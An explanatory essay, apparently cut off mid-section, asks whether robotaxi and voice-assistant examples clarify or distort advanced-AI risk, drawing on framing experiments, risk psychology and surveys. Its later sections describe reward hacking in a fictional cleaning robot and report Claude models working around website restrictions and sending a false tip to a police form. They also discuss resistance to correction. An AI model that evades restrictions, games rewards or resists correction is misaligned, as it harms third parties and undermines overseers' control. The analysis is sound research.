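# Do self-driving cars and voice assistants help or mislead people about the risks of advanced AI?

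## The question, the terms and how framing experiments work

People who explain the risks of advanced AI to a general audience often start with a familiar product, such as a self-driving car or a voice assistant (software like Siri or Alexa that responds to spoken requests). Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work and can act on their own. Advanced-AI risk is the danger that such systems escape human control or enable a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some communicators think a familiar product makes this abstract danger believable, while others think it shifts attention to whether products work reliably. Psychologists, pollsters and campaigners have gathered relevant evidence, but much of it concerns bias, lost jobs or harm to children rather than cars or voice assistants.

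Failures on American freeways in 2026 illustrate the problem. On six occasions in April, driverless cars from the robotaxi company Waymo drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. Three of its cars later entered another construction closure, without hitting anything or hurting anyone, and California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

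Suppose a speaker tells this story to show how a capable machine can follow the wrong priorities while its makers struggle to correct it, and a listener comes away convinced that the cars need better sensors. The listener understood the story as a reliability problem, in which a system fails to do its intended task correctly. The speaker meant a control problem, in which a capable system pursues something its makers did not intend and cannot easily stop. The listener's reading is reasonable, since better recognition of construction zones was part of Waymo's own remedy.

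The story could have had three results. The bridging hypothesis is that a familiar product raises concern about advanced AI or improves understanding of it. The redirection hypothesis is that the product shifts concern from control problems to reliability problems, as happened with this listener. The third possibility is that the story has no effect on what people think about advanced AI, even if it changes their opinion of robotaxis. Redirection is one form of crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces concern about another, or action on it.

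Media researchers use "anchoring" to mean tying an unfamiliar idea to something people already understand. It is unrelated to the better-known anchoring bias, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later estimates towards it. The term goes back to the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, who studied how the French public of the 1950s made sense of psychoanalysis. Höijer (2011), in *Social Representations Theory. A New Theory for Media Research*, treats anchoring as one of two basic mechanisms of communication and applies it to news about climate change.

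The familiar products are now far less capable than the technology they are meant to represent. A voice assistant in 2018 set timers, played songs and answered short questions, one request at a time. By December 2026, the strongest AI models complete programming jobs that would take a professional a full day or longer, work together in large teams, and have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

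### Three kinds of present-day example

Writers on AI risk use "present-day examples" for several quite different things. A device example is a familiar AI product, such as a self-driving car or a voice assistant, that someone uses to explain AI or its risks. A present harm is damage that AI already does or that people widely say it does, such as biased decisions, job losses or harm to children, whether or not a device is involved. The phrase can also refer to present-day behaviour of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, that resembles a control problem, such as working around a restriction to finish a task.

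The categories overlap. A voice assistant that understands some accents worse than others is both a device and a case of bias, and a robotaxi that injures a pedestrian is a device that has done harm. But most cases clearly belong to one category. Hiring software that marks down women's applications does harm but isn't a product most people would recognise. The Highway 101 closure involved a recognisable product and no injury.

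Evidence about one kind of example applies to another only if both share whatever produced the effect. Suppose a story about biased hiring software raises support for regulation because readers are angry on behalf of the rejected applicants. A story about a car driving into an empty construction zone has no victim, so it may not have the same effect. A story about a frontier model evading a restriction already involves some of what worries people about advanced AI, so the audience has less to infer. It may also have drawbacks that the car story lacks. For instance, few listeners have experience of such behaviour to help them judge the story.

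In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of polling for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that "AI is not just one thing". Researchers have asked about particular products, whole fields such as medicine, functions such as automated decisions, and AI in general, and support varies widely with the application. The public may not draw these lines as sharply as researchers do. In a 2018 American survey described in the review, it made little difference whether the questions said "AI", "robots" or both. But that result concerned which applications people thought used the technology, so it does not show that people have the same fears about AI and robots.

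### Five outcomes

Researchers can measure at least five things after someone has heard an example: how worried they are, what they worry about, how accurately they understand the risk, which policies they support, and whether they take any action. A message can change one of these without changing the others, or change two of them in opposite directions.

The table below gives invented results for 500 people, half of whom read the story about the construction zones and half about something unrelated.

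| Answer | Unrelated text | Car story |
|---|---|---|
| Average worry about AI, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Main worry: systems fail at their task | 30% | 52% |
| Main worry: systems escape human control | 24% | 16% |
| Main worry: something else | 46% | 32% |

A campaigner who asked only how worried people were would call the story a success and miss that the share whose main worry was loss of control had dropped by a third.

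That drop may not mean that people have become less afraid of losing control, because a question about the main worry allows each person only one answer, so when one share rises, others have to fall. To find out whether the fear itself has weakened, researchers need to ask people to rate each worry separately. If the average rating for loss of control were 4.8 in both groups, the story would have changed the order of people's worries without making them less afraid of advanced AI. That is a much milder result than crowding out, though the order may matter most to a campaign that needs voters to put advanced AI first.

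A related measure, salience, is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think are important. It is distinct from how worried people say they are when asked about the issue, since someone may tell a pollster that AI is very worrying but not mention it when asked to name the country's biggest problems.

Accuracy is harder to measure than worry. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so a researcher cannot mark a listener's estimate of 5% or 50% as right or wrong. But a researcher can check whether listeners know what the concern is about, for example whether they think the feared system is broken or is highly competent but has the wrong aim. The listener who went home thinking about sensors would fail that check despite being right about cars.

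Studies need to specify which policy people support, just as they need to specify what people worry about. The construction-zone story might win support for stricter road tests but not for limits on training powerful models, and a general question about "regulating AI" would hide the difference. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people's support or opposition in a survey is a poor guide to what they will do, politically or in daily life. Researchers have also studied behaviour much less often than beliefs. In the 189 opinion studies that the review drew on, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe, 4% what they feel and 7% what they do.

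*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on the framing of political issues and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. If AI is like these issues, an example that changes how people answer a questionnaire will usually do little to make them write to a legislator.

### How a framing experiment works

A framing experiment randomly assigns people to read different descriptions of an issue and compares their answers. In the invented study above, a computer randomly chooses which 250 people read about the cars. The people who read the unrelated text form the control group. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should resemble each other in age, politics, interest in technology and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If their answers differ by more than chance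 would explain, the text caused the difference.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the randomisation. The car story might raise more worry than an unrelated text merely because it mentions AI. A speaker who already plans to talk about AI risk needs to know whether the car improves the talk. Testing that requires another group that reads an explanation of advanced-AI risk with no device in it. Many experiments lack such a group, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the device itself.

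A text's main effect is the average difference it makes across all participants. In the table, the main effect on worry is 0.6 points. To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers divide the difference between the two averages by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation) to get an effect size, d. If the spread is 2.4 points, then d = 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With an effect of 0.25, the average reader of the car story would score higher than about 60% of the control group.

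An interaction occurs when the effect of a text depends on something else, such as whether the reader has ever ridden in a driverless taxi. In an example from Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a treatment adds 15 points in one half of the sample and 25 in the other, so the main effect (the average) is 20 and the interaction (the difference) is 10. The effect can also have opposite signs in the two groups. Suppose the car story raises concern about loss of control by 10 points among people who have ridden in a driverless taxi and lowers it by 10 among everyone else. If the groups are the same size, the main effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would report that the story did nothing, even though it helped half of the audience and misled the other half.

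Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With N participants in equal groups and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a main effect is 2σ/√N. For an interaction, which compares the effect in two equal halves of the sample, it is 4σ/√N, because each of the four averages comes from only a quarter of the participants. To reach 80% power at the usual threshold of significance, the true effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error. For a main effect of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), that takes about 500 people.

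If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, and its standard error is twice as large, the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Because precision grows only with the square root of N, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people, or about 8,000. With the original 500, the chance of detecting the interaction is 10%. Gelman adds that the studies that did detect it would, on average, overstate it more than threefold. The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the main effect. If the treatment adds 10 points in one group and 30 in the other, four times the sample is enough, and if it works in only one group, the original sample is enough. The article *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also ties the required sample to the shape of the interaction, and describes interactions as often modest in size.

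Low power is common even for simpler questions. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 16,000 statistical tests and estimated that the median test had about 10% power and that only about one in ten reached 80%. Among the statistically significant results, 15% pointed in the opposite direction from their literature's consensus, and the rest were typically three times too large. A striking result from one small experiment on AI messages therefore deserves less confidence than its significance level suggests.

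The same arithmetic applies to results that seem to show no effect. If the car story had a true effect of d = 0.1, a study of 500 people would detect it only about one time in five. If such a study finds no significant difference, bridging and redirection both remain possible. A null result from a study large enough to rule out all but trivial effects is much better evidence that the example makes no difference.

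Ordinary surveys, if done well, can establish how many people fear advanced AI, or whether owners of voice assistants fear it less than other people do. They cannot establish that owning the device reduced their fear. Calmer people may be more likely to buy a voice assistant in the first place, or a third factor, such as age or income, may affect both the purchase and the fear. Statistical adjustment helps only with the factors that researchers thought to measure.

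Experiments also have limits. Participants are paid to read a text, usually answer within minutes, and often come from online panels that do not represent the population. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it does not make the participants typical. Most also read only one message, with no opposing one. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames. Outside an experiment, a person who hears about a robotaxi in a roadworks zone will probably also hear from the company that runs it.

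## Why a familiar device might help or mislead

### How alike the devices and advanced AI are

An analogy can mislead even an attentive listener if the two things differ in the way that matters most. The table below compares a self-driving car and an older kind of voice assistant with advanced AI. Companies have since rebuilt some assistants on large language models, as Amazon did with Alexa+, and these can do considerably more.

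| Feature | Self-driving car | Voice assistant | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | Largely, though engineers write some rules by hand | Speech recognition yes, many replies no | Almost entirely, if present methods continue |
| Failure in unfamiliar situations | Yes, as in a new construction zone | Yes, as with noisy speech | Likely |
| Imperfectly specified goals | Yes: engineers have to weigh one hazard against another | Slightly: it may carry out the wrong request | Yes, with far more ways to satisfy the letter of a goal |
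| Delegated decisions | Constant, often too fast for a human check | Few, and the user usually notices the result | Constant, across most kinds of work |
| Breadth of ability | Driving | A fixed menu of tasks | Most intellectual work |
| Long-range planning | A route and the next few seconds of traffic | None | Long projects with many steps |
| Resistance to correction | None | None | Possible, and central to the fear |
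| Irreversible harm on a large scale | Deaths and injuries, but no threat to humanity | Very unlikely | Possible, up to extinction |

The upper half of the table covers how a machine comes to do something its makers did not want, and the lower half covers why people might be unable to correct it. A self-driving car is a fair example of learned behaviour or a badly specified goal, but it does not show why anyone should fear extinction from advanced AI.

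The analogy misleads most about progress. If a car drives into a closed road because it misread the signs, a more capable car would fix the problem. But a control problem can get worse as capability grows, because a system with the wrong goal can do more damage if it is better at planning and finding loopholes. Someone who reasons from cars alone may therefore conclude that AI will become safer as it improves, which is the belief the speaker wanted to challenge.

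A fault that is hard to fix is also easy to mistake for resistance to correction. Waymo's cars entered another closure after the company had updated their software, but the cars did nothing to prevent the update, and no robotaxi plans for being switched off or changed. The worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue a goal and can plan ahead. Such a system will do worse at its goal if somebody switches it off or changes its instructions, so avoiding correction could be useful to it whatever the goal is.

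The voice assistant is the weaker of the two analogies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that systems that only produce an output for people, such as speech systems, usually have limited potential to cause harm, whereas machines that control industrial processes can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. But speech systems illustrate one weakness well. A system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its wrong answers, which some of the team had seen in their own work. Anyone whose assistant has played the wrong song without signalling any doubt will recognise the problem.

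### A cleaning robot as a model of stronger systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate the dangers of AI, in the best-known attempt to make a simple device stand for much more powerful machines. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the paper for others in machine learning. Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on superintelligent systems with the wrong goals, and the researchers thought that such extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

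The robot can go wrong in five ways. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras (reward hacking, or meeting the formal measure of success but not the intention behind it). It might throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every decision. While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Or it might try to wash an office pet with soap, having never seen a pet before.

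The difference between these failures matters for the choice between bridging and redirection. The soap and the socket are reliability problems, since a better-trained robot would know what a pet or a socket was. The vase and the cameras come from a wrong objective, which the paper describes as harmful "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so a robot with perfect vision could still turn its cameras off. The paper predicted that reward hacking would become a bigger problem as systems improved, because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to do it in a dangerous way.

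Even a sensible fix can produce something like resistance to correction. Suppose the designers want to protect everything in the office, not only the vase. They could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward, proportional to d(sₜ, s₀), the distance between the office's current state (sₜ) and its starting state (s₀). The robot would then leave the vase alone. But the distance grows whether the employee or the robot moves a chair, so the robot can earn more reward by preventing the employee from moving anything. The designers might instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That removes the conflict with the employee but requires a safe definition of doing nothing, which is difficult if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

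Unlike the car story in the previous section, this example shows the listener how a competent machine can come into conflict with people without being broken or malicious. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells it with a household robot, which might knock a towel over itself to avoid seeing the mess.

The cleaning robot example still doesn't explain most of the lower half of the table. The robot has no skills outside cleaning, and the worst accident in the story is local. Amodei and colleagues argued that the same basic difficulties would matter more as AI took on important functions, but they did not test whether the public would make that connection. The robot is also not a familiar product like a robotaxi. Amodei and colleagues could give it exactly the faults they needed, whereas a speaker who uses a real device also brings in the listener's experience of it and opinion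 of its manufacturer.

### A present-day case with fewer missing features

Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In October 2026 the company described behaviour resembling the robot's in a real and much more general system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company called most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

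In the case that drew the most attention, a Claude model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam.

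The Waymo cars went past barriers because they misjudged them. In the cases of persistence, Claude also went past a barrier, but it did so by finding another way to proceed when something blocked its task. Better perception would not obviously have prevented that, and a more capable model might find more ways around an obstacle. The false tip is closer to the broken vase, since the model was carrying out a task and the task's description apparently did not rule out troubling real people.

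None of this amounts to a loss of control. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and rated the behaviour as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The company was also able to intervene. It changed its training and, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Claude can do a far wider range of tasks than the car and has some ability to plan, but in this case it caused no irreversible harm and did not resist the company's remedy.

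A speaker who uses Claude as the example instead of a robotaxi may therefore still face redirection. A listener could reasonably decide that software that sends false tips to the police is just faulty, or that an incident that ended in a spam folder is nothing to worry about. The structure of an analogy determines what people could learn from it, but what they actually learn depends on memory, attention and emotion. Psychologists have mostly studied these influences using topics other than AI.

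### What comes to mind

The usual argument for using familiar devices as examples starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first letter for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

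In another of their experiments, people listened to lists containing 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Afterwards, 99 people judged which sex had appeared more often, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others, which fits the explanation.

The letter result held up in 2016, when a replication project called Many Labs 3 repeated the task with about 2,900 participants and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.50), according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications. But the choice of letters allows another explanation. Tversky and Kahneman used five of the eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first. Most consonants are more common at the beginning of words, so a participant who knew only that general pattern would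 have got all five wrong without trying to recall any words.

Both experiments concerned things that people can count, unlike catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that when an event is essentially unique, people either search their memory for similar cases or try to construct a story that leads to the outcome. Their example was a doctor who wonders whether a patient is suicidal and remembers earlier patients.

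Device examples should have opposite effects depending on which of the two methods a listener uses. If the listener searches for similar cases and thinks a robotaxi resembles advanced AI, remembering a robotaxi failure should make a catastrophe seem more likely, which is bridging. If the listener tries to imagine how events might unfold, the robotaxi makes malfunctions such as road accidents easier to picture but leaves the idea of a machine escaping human control as vague as before, which favours redirection. Availability therefore supports using device examples only if the audience already accepts the similarity that the speaker is trying to establish.

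Films also shape how people picture AI, so a familiar device has to compete with them. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, found that popular stories about AI favour humanoid bodies and extreme outcomes. An analysis of film subtitles presented there identified control, or its loss, as a recurring theme in films about AI. For people who already think of killer robots, the example of a self-driving car may correct a false picture of the technology but also remove their only picture of lost control. They could then understand AI better but worry about it less.

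Psychologists have long used availability to explain people's fear of dangers. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people died each year from 41 causes, and concluded that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones. *Availability*, an essay in the Read the Sequences collection on human reasoning, reports that participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. The essay considers the obvious explanation that people hear more about some kinds of death than others.

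Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested that explanation by combining the original data with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic causes too much coverage in all three countries, but participants overestimated them, relative to quiet causes, only in the original American study. The combined data were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did. People's estimates followed the number of cases they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances, not the amount of media coverage.

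If fear of AI works in the same way, a ride in a robotaxi may affect it more than a news story about one. That would make it harder to raise concern about advanced AI, because most people's encounters with AI products are uneventful and nobody knows someone who died in an AI catastrophe. But the three studies had only 204 participants in total, and they measured people's estimates of how often known causes kill, not their worry about a new danger. Pachur notes that the media may still affect people's general level of concern.

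### Examples that feel close

A familiar device may also help because it is part of the listener's own life. The evidence usually cited for this is the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better if they have related it to themselves. In *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977) asked people a question about each of a series of adjectives, such as whether it rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word or described them. In a surprise memory test, people recalled an adjective best if they had been asked whether it described them.

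Symons and Johnson (1997), in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, combined two decades of experiments and confirmed that people remember words better when they relate them to themselves. The advantage was smaller when the comparison group related the words to someone they knew well. They concluded that the effect occurs because people have rich, well-organised knowledge of themselves to which they can attach new material. A product that someone uses every day may offer some of the same advantage.

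The self-reference effect predicts that the owner of a voice assistant will remember a story about voice assistants, but not whether they will remember it as a story about a wrong goal or about poor speech recognition. By itself, then, the effect supports neither bridging nor redirection. Burnkrant and Unnava (1989), in *Self-Referencing*, found that people who related an advertisement to themselves processed its arguments more thoroughly, which made the quality of those arguments more important. Owners who know how limited their device is may therefore be especially quick to notice that the analogy is weak.

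Psychological distance provides a more direct argument for bridging. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) argue that people think about remote events in abstract terms and near events in concrete ones. Events can be remote in time, in space, in the people they affect or in how likely they seem. In one early experiment, students described activities they imagined doing either the next day or the next year. They tended to describe why they would do something when it was a year away, and how they would do it when it was a day away.

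A catastrophe from advanced AI is remote in several of these ways: it lies in the future, has never happened and has no particular victim. A robotaxi in the next street is not remote in any of them, so communicators who want to make the danger feel closer have an obvious reason to talk about it. But under the same theory, if closeness makes people think about how and not why, a nearby robotaxi should draw their attention to cameras, signs and road layouts, and away from the general question of what happens when a capable machine has the wrong aim.

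Climate campaigners tried this approach first, with disappointing results. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, found that British people who felt closer to climate change were also more concerned about it. But that was a survey, and the concern may have come first. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018) tested the idea experimentally in *Does Reduced Psychological Distance Increase Climate Engagement?* They made the effects of climate change seem nearer, but this did not increase support for policies against it.

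*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) showed that most people already saw climate change as happening now and near them, and that making it feel closer did not consistently lead people to act. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed experiments on the broader theory of psychological distance and concluded that selective publication of positive results had substantially inflated the reported effects.

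A campaigner who describes a local flood is describing an actual effect of climate change, whereas a robotaxi in a construction zone is at best related to the dangers of advanced AI. If making climate change feel closer did little for climate policy, using robotaxis to make advanced AI feel closer should probably do less for AI policy.

### One case and the larger problem

When a device is used as an example, the audience has to generalise from one case, and people often do this too readily. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, gave participants a vivid article about a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. They told some readers that her long stay was typical and others that most recipients left much sooner. Both groups ended up with less favourable attitudes to welfare recipients than people who had not read the article, and being told that she was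 unusual made little difference.

Communication researchers later developed exemplification theory from such findings. According to this theory, individual cases in a news report shape the audience's view of an issue more than the accompanying statistics do. In radio experiments by Brosius and Bathelt (1994), described in *The Utility of Exemplars in Persuasive Communications*, listeners judged what most people thought largely from the handful of interviews they had heard, even when the presenter gave figures that contradicted them.

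According to this theory, one striking robotaxi failure should influence people more than an expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Whether that produces bridging depends on what they think the failure is an example of. The woman in the article was plainly an example of a welfare recipient, but a robotaxi is an example of Waymo's cars, of driverless vehicles, of AI and of machines that act without supervision. We can't tell from the theory which of these categories people will choose. Experiments on how people generalise from one machine's failure to others are direct evidence about that choice.

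Researchers also disagree about why cases influence people and how far that influence extends. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed the laboratory evidence and found little sign that vivid language or pictures made messages more persuasive, although case histories often outweighed statistics. A later meta-analysis of health messages, *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015), found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. A campaigner might therefore use statistics to help people understand advanced-AI risk and stories to persuade them to sign a petition.

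The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied another effect of reporting on individual cases. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) distinguishes episodic news, which depicts particular people and events, from thematic news, which places an issue in a wider context. In Iyengar's experiments, participants watched television reports and then said who they thought was responsible for the problem. They were more likely to hold poor people themselves responsible after episodic reports about poverty, and more often pointed to society and government after thematic ones.

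A robotaxi incident is an episodic story. By analogy with Iyengar's results, people who hear it should blame somebody close to the event, such as the engineers who wrote the software or the manager who sent the cars out. They would then naturally favor a recall or a fine for one company. Control problems call for a thematic explanation, because the concern is that present methods of building AI may produce systems with unintended goals whichever company uses them. Episodic framing is therefore one of the stronger theoretical reasons to expect redirection, and it applies to the policies people want as much as to what they fear.

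The effect varied between issues in Iyengar's own experiments, and it depends partly on emotion. Gross (2008), in *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, had people read a column against mandatory prison sentences that either told one prisoner's story or discussed the issue in general. The general version was more persuasive overall, but the personal story aroused sympathy and pity, and readers who felt these emotions moved towards the columnist's position. A story about an empty construction zone gives readers nobody to pity, so it may have the drawback of an episodic frame without the emotion that can offset it. A story about a robotaxi injuring a child might work differently because it could arouse pity.

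### Whether worries compete

Redirecting concern toward self-driving cars would do the most damage if people had a fixed amount of it, because any worry about cars would then leave less for advanced AI. The psychologist Elke Weber called this idea the "finite pool of worry" in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), an article on why global warming did not frighten people more. The main support for the idea came from a study of farmers in Argentina by Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004). As the farmers became more worried about the climate, they reported less worry about political risks, although the political situation had not improved.

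The 2020 pandemic was a much larger test, because if worry were finite, fear of COVID-19 should have reduced fear of climate change. *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (Evensen et al., 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. It found little evidence that their concern about climate change had diminished, and they rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

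Sisco and colleagues (2023), including Weber, who originated the phrase "finite pool of worry", then examined worry and attention separately in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*. Attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. The finding about worry is some of the best evidence against the strong version of the idea.

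An older experiment suggests why worries might rise together. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read a newspaper-style account of a tragic death and then estimate how many people died from various causes. Reading the story raised their estimates whether or not the cause resembled the one in the story. Johnson and Tversky thought a sad or frightening story put people in a mood that made the world in general seem more dangerous.

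Given these findings, a robotaxi accident probably does not make people less worried about losing control of advanced AI, and may even make them slightly more worried. But it is quite plausible that robotaxis crowd out advanced AI by taking up limited space in newspapers and time in legislatures. Advanced AI could then become less salient even if the same number of people say that it worries them.

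### What each hypothesis predicts

Researchers can fit almost any result to these theories unless they say in advance which results would count against each one. Suppose an experiment compares explanations of advanced-AI risk that mention a familiar device with explanations that don't. If bridging is correct, people who read about the device should worry more about loss of control or understand it better. If redirection is correct, they should be more likely to describe the danger as malfunction and to prefer product testing to limits on training powerful models.

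If people can only worry so much, loss of control over AI should fall both in their ranking of dangers and in the rating they give it separately. If only their attention is limited, it should fall in the ranking alone. The pandemic studies make the second result more likely.

The effect of mood could easily be mistaken for bridging. If a frightening story about a car works through mood, it should make people worry more about advanced AI, but also about floods, disease and other dangers unrelated to machines. An experiment can detect this by asking about an unrelated risk. If worry about that risk rises as much as worry about AI, the story has made people more anxious without teaching them anything about AI. Under exemplification, people may instead draw conclusions only about cars, and their views of advanced AI may not change.

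The cleaning robot example suggests that the type of failure may matter more than the device. A robotaxi that fails to see a sign is as familiar as one that evades a restriction to arrive sooner, but only the evasion illustrates a control problem. The two stories should have similar effects if people respond to familiarity, but if they respond to the type of failure, the missed sign should produce redirection and the evasion should produce bridging.

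## What surveys show about devices, AI and fear of advanced AI

### What people count as AI

A self-driving car can teach people about advanced AI only if they think of the car as AI, and in 2018 many Americans did not. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults that year and asked some of them which of ten technologies used artificial intelligence. All ten used AI or machine learning, the method of training software on examples. According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the 2019 report on the survey, 63% chose virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, 56% chose driverless cars and 55% chose smart speakers. Most did not choose Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

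The technologies that a majority of respondents said use AI, including driverless cars, voice assistants, social robots and autonomous drones, all talk to people or move by themselves. Cars and voice assistants were therefore better examples of AI than most products, although more than four in ten respondents did not say that driverless cars use it.

Zhang and Dafoe suggested several reasons for the low figures. One was that some respondents were not paying attention, since even among people asked about robotics, only 68% chose industrial robots. Another was that many knew little about AI. People may also stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace, which researchers call the AI effect. If so, a robotaxi will become a weaker example of AI as passengers get used to it.

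The question also tested the effect of wording by showing each respondent one of four terms at random: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. The term affected how many people chose each of the ten technologies except social robots. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports each difference as an F-statistic, which compares the variation between the four groups with the variation within them. It was 56 for industrial robots and 37 for Google Search, but only 9 for driverless cars, the lowest of the nine affected technologies. People who saw "automation" chose about one more technology than people who saw "AI". The choice of term therefore changes which products people have in mind, but it matters less for driverless cars than for most of the others.

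About 82% of respondents agreed that these technologies "require careful management", and agreement did not differ detectably whether the question said "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots".

Zhang and Dafoe came close to testing whether examples affect attitudes to AI. They asked people whether they supported developing AI, after showing them a definition and five present-day applications chosen at random from a list of 14. Overall, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Neither the chapter nor its statistical appendix compares the people who saw a given application with those who did not.

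Someone could still make that comparison because the data are public (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019, *Appendix A*). Each application should have appeared in 5 of every 14 definitions, so about 714 people saw it and 1,286 did not. Groups of that size would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.13). But the comparison would measure support for developing AI, not fear of losing control of it. The applications the chapter mentions (translation, image classification and disease diagnosis) are also not devices.

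For *From Tools to Thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected more than 12,000 over 12 months and sorted them into 20 common types. Over the year, the metaphors became warmer and made AI seem more human. They also helped predict people's trust in AI and willingness to use it, but the study did not test whether a metaphor changes anyone's fear of advanced AI.

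These metaphors may affect how people understand a device example. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably see a robotaxi in a closed lane as a broken tool, while someone who thinks of AI as a thief already pictures it doing things people don't want. If so, the same story could produce redirection in the former and bridging in the latter.

### Whether worry about driving goes with worry about AI

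If familiar devices make people worry about AI, we might expect the people who worry most about those devices to worry most about AI too. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used answers from 5,255 American adults to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey that asked about both AI and road safety.

Six of the AI questions measured worry about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and lost jobs. Three others measured whether people were more excited or concerned, whether they trusted AI with important decisions and whether they thought regulation had gone far enough. None covered extinction or loss of control, so the study is evidence of attitudes to present harms. Six of the road-safety questions were about hazards such as speeding, drunk driving and drivers using their phones.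 Only one question involved an AI device, and in it people compared AI with human drivers.

The researchers used latent class analysis, a method for finding groups of people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. The probability of a given set of answers is Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ ρⱼₖ, where πₖ is the share of the population in class k and ρⱼₖ is the chance that someone in that class gives the observed answer to question j. Multiplying the chances assumes that, within a class, knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another.

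They settled on four classes. In the table, a lower score for phone use means people saw it as a bigger problem, and a higher score in the last column means they had a better opinion of human drivers.

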